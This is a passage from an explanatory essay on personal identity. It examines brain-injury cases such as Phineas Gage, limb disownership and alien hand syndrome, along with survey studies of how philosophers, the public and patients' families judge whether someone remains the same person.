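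It is also doubtful that the stream of experience really breaks. A woman whose experience was continuous, but who forgot it within a minute, would also feel that she had just regained consciousness. The patients could follow and answer questions, so their experience must have been continuous for at least several seconds. Servais and colleagues did not systematically test how the patients judged the passage of time, and they present the cases as a source of hypotheses. They also note that severe amnesia does not usually seem to cause these awakenings. H.M. sometimes said that his state was "like waking from a dream", but it is unclear whether he had the same sudden experience.

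### What happened to Phineas Gage

Phineas Gage, the most famous case of changed character, kept his memory. On 13 September 1848, Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, was packing explosive into a rock when it went off and drove a thirteen-pound iron bar through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. The bar damaged his left frontal lobe, but he was speaking again within minutes. Later writers have added much to the story that people did not report at the time.

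Harlow, the local doctor who treated Gage, described him in *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head* as an energetic man of temperate habits before the accident. About a year after the accident, the Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow observed Gage in Boston for several weeks. In his 1850 report, *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar*, Bigelow judged that Gage had recovered completely in mind and body, according to Schleim (2022) in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*.

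Harlow gave a very different account in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. *A Wonderful Skull*, a report of his lecture from that year, describes Gage after the accident as "capricious, fitful, irreverent, impatient of restraint, vacillating". Gage told his nephews and nieces invented stories of narrow escapes and became very fond of pets. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", according to the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*.

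Neither doctor was a neutral witness. Schleim points out that Harlow was sympathetic to phrenology, which assigned character traits to particular parts of the brain, while Bigelow opposed the idea that mental functions had separate locations. Bigelow also hadn't known Gage before the accident. Gage probably changed, but nobody gave him anything like a modern psychological test, and brain damage was not the only possible cause. He had survived a terrifying injury and a serious infection, his face was scarred, and his employers would not give him his old job back.

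Later writers turned Gage into a violent, drunken drifter who could not hold down a job. Schleim assessed 25 journal articles published between 1994 and 2020. Of these, 23 described a change in personality and 13 gave Gage traits resembling those of a psychopath, but only four mentioned that he found work again and led a fairly stable life. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas*, a case report from March 2026, still describes him as "violent".

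Gage worked for about a year and a half at a livery stable, then moved to Chile in the 1850s and drove coaches there. Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote a book about the case, collects the evidence for Gage's recovery in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*. An 1860 advertisement for the coach route between Valparaiso and Santiago describes a 13-hour journey starting at four in the morning. A driver would have had to manage the horses, collect fares and look after passengers, and Gage did this work in a foreign country. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who knew him in Chile, said that he had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Macmillan suggests that the strict routine helped Gage regain control of his life. Gage began moving restlessly from job to job only after he developed seizures, in the last months of his life.

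This evidence has gaps too. The advertisement shows what the job required but not how often Gage did it, and *A Wonderful Skull* reports that he drove a coach only "occasionally". Trevitt, like Bigelow, had not known Gage before the accident, so he could easily have missed a moderate change of character, though he would probably have noticed if Gage had been a violent drunk.

Gage's recovery in Chile makes it hard to take "no longer Gage" literally. If the change in his character ended one person's life and began another's, his recovery must have either brought the original man back or produced a third. It is much simpler to suppose that one man changed twice. Parfit's theory allows this, because Gage kept his memories and most of his abilities. His friends noticed a change in the features they thought made him who he was.

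Patient E.V.R. is a better-documented modern example. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a community leader until surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The operation damaged the lower and inner parts of both lobes. Afterwards his personality changed profoundly, he had difficulty with emotions and social life, and he lost respect for social conventions.

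E.V.R.'s doctors knew where the damage was, so his case is stronger evidence than Gage's that injury to these regions can change someone's character, but no stronger evidence that it can end a person's existence. That conclusion assumes that a person must keep particular social and moral traits to continue existing, which would also imply that people can cease to exist through religious conversion or bad company. Researchers have used surveys to study the separate question of how relatives and the public judge such changes.

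### Limbs that patients disown

Some people with brain damage deny that one of their own limbs belongs to them, and often say that it is someone else's. This delusion, called somatoparaphrenia, usually affects the left side of the body after a stroke in the right hemisphere, according to *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*. Disowning a limb is distinct from denying that it is paralysed. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* explains that some patients admit that the arm is paralysed but insist it is not theirs, while others recognise a paralysed arm as their own but insist they can move it.

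Numbness does not fully explain the delusion either. *Have I Been Touched?* describes two patients who seemed unable to feel touch on the arm they disowned. When researchers moved the arm to the unaffected side of space, the patients could report touches on it but still denied that the arm was theirs.

These two patients are good evidence against the idea that a disowned limb belongs to a second subject. The person who felt the touch also said the arm was not hers. No second subject claimed the arm, and a paralysed arm does nothing to suggest that another mind is using it. The patient has a false belief about where her body ends, which requires only one subject.

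These patients were conscious of what affected the arm but did not regard it as their own. Locke did not distinguish the two, since he thought that a hand is part of a person as long as she is conscious of what affects it and concerned about it. An animalist can say that the arm is part of the patient because it is part of a living organism, whatever she feels or believes. But this does not favour animalism over its rivals as an account of persistence, because they all allow that people survive losing an arm.

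Milder forms of disownership may be common. Cataldo, Tipura and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling covert disownership after stroke*, tested 105 people within 17 days of a first stroke. The patients marked on a vertical scale how much a hand, forearm, leg or cheek belonged to them, and many also marked how much it felt like their own. About 30% rated at least one part on the affected side unusually low compared with the same part on the other side. Most of them still answered correctly when an examiner pointed to the part and asked whose it was. The low ratings occurred after damage to either hemisphere, whereas earlier interview-based studies had found disownership mainly after damage to the right.

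This challenges the view that disownership is a rare and bizarre delusion, but the 30% figure should be interpreted cautiously because healthy people gave such uniform ratings that even a modest drop could count as abnormal. A patient who feels that her hand is not *completely* hers is very different from one who thinks it belongs to her doctor. The figure also gives no reason to think that almost a third of stroke patients contain a second subject.

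### Hands that act against a patient's wishes

Patients with an alien hand usually know that the hand is theirs but cannot control what it does. In *Alien Hand*, Mark (2025) distinguishes three main types. After damage to the inner surface of a frontal lobe, the opposite hand may grab anything within reach. Damage to the corpus callosum tends to make one hand interfere with the other in more elaborate ways, such as closing a book while the other is turning its pages. After damage further back in the brain, patients may lose feeling in an arm that then drifts upwards or even attacks them. One woman's hand knocked off her glasses, and she talked to it to try to make it behave.

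The callosal type of alien hand syndrome looks most like the work of a second subject. *Alien Hand Syndrome Secondary to Acute Anterior Corpus Callosum Infarction* (Kaleel and Kaleel, 2026) describes a 50-year-old woman whose left hand began to interfere with her right after a stroke damaged her corpus callosum. The usual explanation is that the injury leaves each hemisphere able to perceive, plan and act independently, so the two may compete for control of the body. Usually only one hemisphere can speak, which would explain why the patient cannot say what the alien hand is trying to do.

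Mark also suggests that the silent hemisphere may react impulsively to movements that the other hemisphere starts. In several cases, an examiner asked a patient to do something with the right hand, and the alien left hand did it first. This looks more like a response to a cue than the pursuit of a goal of its own, as does the way some patients' hands grab whatever is near them. Mark's explanation has not been properly tested either, but it accounts for conflict between the hands without assuming a second set of wishes.

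Two other recent cases show that an alien hand does not require a damaged callosum. *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage* (Demir, Karakuş Dilbaz and Memur, 2026) describes an 86-year-old man whose right hand began to conflict with his left after a bleed in the brainstem. His strength was normal, but he had largely lost his sense of where his right arm was. *Alien hand syndrome as the initial presentation of posterior cerebral artery infarction* (Alabandi and Gaw, 2026) reports a 79-year-old man whose unwanted movements stopped within two days of a stroke. If every alien hand belonged to a second subject, one would have appeared and disappeared in that time. These cases show that conflict between the hands is not enough to establish a second subject, though they do not exclude one in patients with callosal damage.

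Alien hand is also uncommon when the callosum is damaged. Mark cites a series of 157 patients with strokes there, only five of whom developed it. In another series, three of 15 callosotomy patients had a lasting alien hand, and all three were left-handed with language in both hemispheres. Someone who counts two subjects in every split brain can reply that the two usually cooperate. But then the conflict depends on something besides a second subject, and that factor might be enough to explain the conflict without one.

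Better evidence would show that the hand's actions fit together as those of someone with beliefs and goals. Suppose a patient's left hand keeps undoing the buttons her right hand fastens. An experimenter could ask her to button a shirt on a dummy, then put on a jacket and zip it up. If the left hand merely reversed what the right hand did, it would undo the dummy's buttons too. Someone who wanted to take off her own clothes would leave the dummy alone and pull down the zip.

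The experimenter could also show a question to the right hemisphere and let the left hand answer by choosing a picture, out of the patient's sight. If the answers correctly predicted what the hand did next, and the patient could not explain them aloud, that would be good evidence of intentions she could not report. The evidence would be stronger if the hand's actions followed an earlier plan and changed when something got in the way. Even then, one would have to decide whether a single subject had become divided or there were two. But P.S., who spelled out sensible answers to questions whose key words he could not say, came much closer to providing such evidence than a patient whose hand unzips his jacket while he is shaving.

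## Surveys of philosophers, the public and patients' families

Philosophers often support a theory of identity by appealing to what most people would think about a case, and families often say that a brain injury has turned someone they love into a different person. Surveys can measure how common such judgements are and what prompts them. It is harder to tell whether the judgements are about a person's continued existence, because people also use "the same person" to talk about character.

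### What philosophers believe

The PhilPapers survey of 2020 invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to answer up to 100 questions, and 23% of them finished it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the views of the 1,615 who answered the question about personal identity:

| View | Accepted it or leaned towards it | Chose only this view |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Biological | 19.1% | 15.6% |
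| Further fact | 14.9% | 13.4% |

On the further-fact view, identity involves something beyond the physical and psychological facts, roughly as Butler and Reid believed. The remaining 31.6% combined several views or gave another answer. The psychological view is the most popular, but fewer than half of these philosophers support it.

The question had no separate option for the brain. Someone who agrees with McMahan might have chosen the biological view, the psychological view or neither, so the figures don't show how many philosophers think the brain grounds personal identity.

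The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter. About 35% thought the traveller survives and 40% thought he dies. More philosophers favoured the psychological view than thought the traveller survives, so some who favoured that view probably accept Parfit's Narrow version, which requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause. Of those who answered a further question, 27% thought a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain.

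These are still the latest figures from a large survey of philosophers. In departments comparable to those in the first survey (2009), answers on personal identity and the teletransporter were not among the ten that had changed most.

### Brains, bodies and memories in transplant stories

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. Participants then said whether the person they knew was the patient with that person's brain, the patient with that person's body, or neither. In some versions, both patients had also lost their memories or their moral conscience. The table gives the results of the first study (290 people), then the second (288 people).

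| What both patients lost | Chose the brain | Chose the body | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76%, 65% | 6%, 10% | 18%, 26% |
| Memories | 63%, 60% | 5%, 9% | 32%, 31% |
| Moral conscience | 51%, 59% | 9%, 8% | 40%, 33% |

No more than one in ten people chose the body in any version, so Olson is right to admit that most people disagree with him about transplants. The results are less helpful for deciding between the brain and the mind, because the patient who lost her memories kept her character and the one who lost her conscience kept her memories.

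In 2010, Nichols and Bruno repeated an older experiment by Blok, Newman and Rips that kept the brain the same and varied the memories. They asked people to rate from 0 to 9 whether a man was still himself after surgeons had moved his brain to a new body. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, the average was 5.95 if his memories had survived and 4.09 if they had not. Ratings were higher when the memories survived, but both averages are close to the middle of the scale.

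Nichols and Bruno also tested Williams's suggestion that people answer differently when they imagine a case from the inside. In their story, doctors permanently erase a patient's memories, thoughts and personality, and the patient later faces pain. According to a review by David Shoemaker and Kevin Tobia, 75% of people agreed that the patient would feel the pain when the story was about "you", and 72% agreed when it was about "Jerry", so the change in wording made almost no difference.

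By contrast, over 80% of people disagreed with the more abstract statement that a future person could be you without any of your memories. Nichols and Bruno suspect that the story about pain encourages people to say that the patient survives, because it mentions only one person before the operation and one after it. But the abstract question may be misleading too, since people can answer it without thinking of anyone with amnesia. Few people who had met K.C., who remembered no events from his life, would have said that the young man who had the motorcycle accident no longer existed.

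*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* also describes a much larger test of such stories. The researchers excluded about half of the 1,517 participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The rest each read one of eight stories. In some, doctors moved the patient's brain to a new body, and in others they wiped the brain to stop an infection. The procedure either succeeded or went wrong, and half of the stories ended with painful injections. In every version, most people said they would survive or would feel the pain, even when the researchers had meant the story to preserve neither their psychology nor their body.

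In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before the procedure with the patient after it. Most still said they would survive, and the change had no detectable effect. This is surprising if people ground identity in the stream of experience, as Dainton does.

The researchers suggest that people may believe in a featureless soul, or may think survival requires very little. There are simpler explanations. In the transplant stories, the patient's brain reached the new body even when its contents did not survive, so people may have assumed the patient went with it. People may also have taken "Do you survive the procedure?" in its ordinary medical sense, in which a patient who wakes up after an operation has survived it, whatever has happened to her memories.

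Many people also accept that one person can be in two places at once, which philosophers consider impossible. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri gave people a story in which surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. When the patients woke up, his wife hugged one and his mother hugged the other. About 73% of people said the best description was that Derek had hugged both women. In a similar story about a teletransporter, 70% said the same, and 56% placed Derek on both Venus and Mars.

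These answers do not refute the argument from fission, because it depends on the logic of identity. People may have meant that each patient has an equally good claim to be called Derek, which Parfit could accept. If so, people who use someone's name for a later person are not always judging that the two are numerically identical, which makes many other survey answers harder to interpret.

### When relatives say someone has changed

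Surveys of families avoid one weakness of these stories, because relatives judge changes they have actually seen. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, recruited 248 people through online support groups for families and friends of patients. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

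About three-quarters of the participants were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. Participants rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss, language problems and depression, and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the disease began. The researchers analysed the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, separately from the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity and humour.

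Four questions measured whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. The average answers were:

| Question and scale | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
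| Are the changes superficial (0) or deep (100)? | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |

Of the three diseases, frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on answers to all four questions, although relatives thought all three interfered about equally with daily life. Even so, the average answer to whether the patient was the same person underneath was in the middle of the scale.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a structural equation model, which combines answers to related questions into a single underlying measure and estimates how strongly each symptom predicts the outcome when the other symptoms stay the same. The coefficient for moral change was 0.73. If two patients differed by one standard deviation in moral change but were alike in everything else the model includes, their predicted scores for perceived identity change would differ by 0.73 standard deviations.

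The coefficient for language problems was 0.15, while those for memory loss (−0.03) and change in the less moral traits (−0.005) were indistinguishable from zero. Together, the predictors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity change.

The finding about morality also held within each form of dementia, but the finding about memory is less secure. The main model used 15 ratings of moral traits but only one of memory loss, and a single rating is usually less reliable. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, they combined five ratings of memory loss, and the coefficient for memory loss rose to 0.28, about half the coefficient for moral change. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with only 114 patients, that is weak evidence that memory loss has no effect.

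One relative also gave all of a patient's ratings at the same time. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge his honesty and kindness more harshly as a result. Strohminger and Nichols found that perceived identity change could statistically explain the link between moral change and a worsening relationship, and that the estimated effects were weaker when they reversed the order. But ratings taken at one time cannot establish which change came first. Following families from the time of diagnosis would be a better test.

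### Changes for the better and for the worse

The cases that philosophers and neurologists discuss usually involve people who change for the worse. In a 2015 study, Kevin Tobia gave people one of two versions of the Phineas Gage story. In one, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then read that Art thinks the man has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks the original man no longer exists and a different person has replaced him. People agreed with Bart more when the man became cruel.

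Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues found the same result with 268 people in *One—But Not the Same*. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Gage became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. Both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so people on average still thought Gage was the same person, but they were less certain when he became cruel.

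Shoemaker and Tobia describe research that helps to explain the difference. Molouki and Bartels found that people also consider improvements in personality, preferences or memories less disruptive than deteriorations, though the gap is largest for morality. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people tend to think everyone has a "true self" that is good. A man who becomes kind can therefore seem more fully himself.

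What people consider good depends on their values. One of Newman's stories described Mark, an evangelical Christian who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Only liberal participants identified the attraction with his true self. People with different values understandably disagree about which features make Mark who he is, but whether he still exists can hardly depend on the politics of the person judging him. This is a good reason to think that such answers concern his sense of identity.

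### How patients see themselves

Mascialino, Cañadas and colleagues (2022), in *Self-concept 6 months after traumatic brain injury*, asked 33 patients to rate themselves as they had been before the injury, as they were now and as they would ideally be. The researchers then calculated the distance between these selves. If a patient's past and present ratings differ by 3 points on one scale and 4 on another, for example, the distance is

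√(3² + 4²) = 5.

A large distance means that she thinks she has changed a great deal, but it cannot show that she thinks she has replaced someone else, because she has to rate both selves as her own in the test.

*A Longitudinal Study of Relationships between Identity Continuity and Anxiety* (2017) reviews research in which people with brain injuries often felt a discrepancy between who they were and who they had been, and in which this discrepancy was related to mood disorders. In *Cognitive rehabilitation groups* (2015), a South African study, patients described a kind of break between the person before the injury and the person after it. One did not want old acquaintances to visit because "They all remember me the way I was." This patient still used "me" for the person both before and after the injury.

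Patients may also focus on different changes from those that trouble their relatives. In *The Impact of a Recent Concussion on College-Aged Individuals with Co-Occurring Anxiety* (2023), one student who no longer felt as smart spoke of "not being me". Another felt the same about snapping at her mother. Strohminger and Nichols suggested that competence might matter especially when people judge their own identity. The students' remarks fit this suggestion but do not test it, because their injuries were much milder than dementia and nobody asked their families the same questions.

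Studies that do compare patients with relatives mostly ask about behaviour. In *Specificity of Cognitive and Behavioral Complaints in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2015), people with mild brain injuries reported problems, but their relatives noticed no significant change in apathy, self-control or planning. The relatives may have missed difficulties that the patients could feel. In dementia, the patient is more likely to miss the problem, because many patients are unaware of their illness or cannot remember what they used to be like. For example, K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, described her former character as her present one.

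When a patient and a relative disagree, the disagreement alone does not show who is right. Barrett, McLellan and McKinlay (2013), in *Self versus Family Ratings of the Frontal Systems Behaviour Scale*, noted that researchers often use relatives' ratings to assess how well patients understand their own condition, but that few had studied how accurate the relatives were. To study identity, it would be better to ask both the patient and a relative whether the patient is still the same person underneath, and which changes led them to their answers.

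### Two meanings of "a different person"

In 2018 Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that research on moral change had confused identity with similarity. If Jim loses his conscience after an accident, people may reasonably say that he seems like a different person, but they still think that his passport is valid and that he owes his old debts.

Families' remarks about themselves support this objection. In *Supported storytelling through the 'Life Threads' approach for family members* (2026), one relative says, "I know I'm not the person I was before the brain injury." This relative has no brain injury, but caring for someone else has changed their life. Nobody would take the remark to mean that the relative had literally become a different human being.

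Some remarks sound more literal. In *Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage and Clinical Decision-Making* (2023), a relative of a woman who had survived a brain haemorrhage said, "She will no longer exist", but then added that "she's just someone different", still using "she" for the same woman. These remarks are better understood as grief over a profound change than as a belief that one woman has replaced another.

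In Lithuanian, *tas pats* can mean numerically the same, while *toks pats* means the same in kind. Everett and colleagues report that when Berniūnas and Dranseika made this distinction explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more likely to agree that someone was the same person after losing his memories. Some earlier evidence that people think numerical identity depends on memory may therefore have reflected judgements about similarity.

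Schwenkler and colleagues tested the objection by adding plain questions to Tobia's experiment. They asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. About 92% answered "one" when Gage became cruel, and 93% when he became kind. Participants also strongly agreed that the man after the accident used to have the opposite character. The direction of the change affected how much they agreed with Bart but not how many people they counted.

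These percentages may be slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 33 people who counted three or more, and because participants read that the doctors' patient survived, which makes "one" the natural answer. In a second experiment, Schwenkler and colleagues removed wording that implied a single person from a story about Jim, who loses either his memories or his conscience after brain surgery. Across the two experiments, they found no evidence that these differences affected judgements of numerical identity.

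Everett and colleagues replied to Starmans and Bloom by studying moral duties. People have special duties to their own mothers, even when their mothers change jobs or hairstyles. If participants thought that a loved one who lost their conscience had changed but was still the same person, their sense of duty should stay the same. In the first brain-swap study, participants learned that only one of the two patients could live. When the patients had lost their consciences, 23% of participants chose to save neither, compared with 5% when the patients had lost their memories and 7% when they had lost nothing.

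This reply depends on the assumption that duties change only when identity does. But a woman may think she owes less to a husband who has become cruel without thinking she is married to somebody new. The second study also counts against the assumption. Participants felt less duty to care for the patient with their loved one's brain if the patient had lost either memories or conscience, but neither loss affected their ratings of whether the patient was still that person.

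Everett and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest that people move between the two meanings without clearly separating them. An answer on a seven-point scale may reflect both. But when a question makes the meaning clear, for example by asking how many people there are, the evidence favours Starmans and Bloom.

### From opinions to persistence

The surveys are good evidence that people give great weight to moral character when they judge whether someone seems like the same person. This matters to families, whose relationships suffer when a patient seems to have become a stranger. Relatives' answers depended much more on kindness and honesty than on memory, which philosophers would need to explain if they claim that memory is central to how people recognise one another.

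Surveys can also correct claims about what everyone finds obvious. As philosophers expected, most people say that the person goes where the brain goes in a transplant story. But most also accept that Derek can be in two places, and Williams's change from "he" to "you" had little effect. A theory that relies on everyone having the same reaction is weaker if most people do not have it.

Even a widely shared reaction is only indirect evidence about what it takes for a person to persist. If Olson is right that people's answers about transplants come from habit, surveying more people would make the percentages more precise without making the answers more likely to be true.

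Conventionalism is the view that personal identity depends partly on people's beliefs, language or social practices. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* distinguishes several versions of it. If the view were correct, surveys would bear more directly on whether someone remains the same person, but a conventionalist would still have to decide which practices count. Relatives may say that a patient seems like a stranger, but they also call him by his old name, and most of those in Strohminger and Nichols's study were describing someone they still regarded as their husband, wife or partner.
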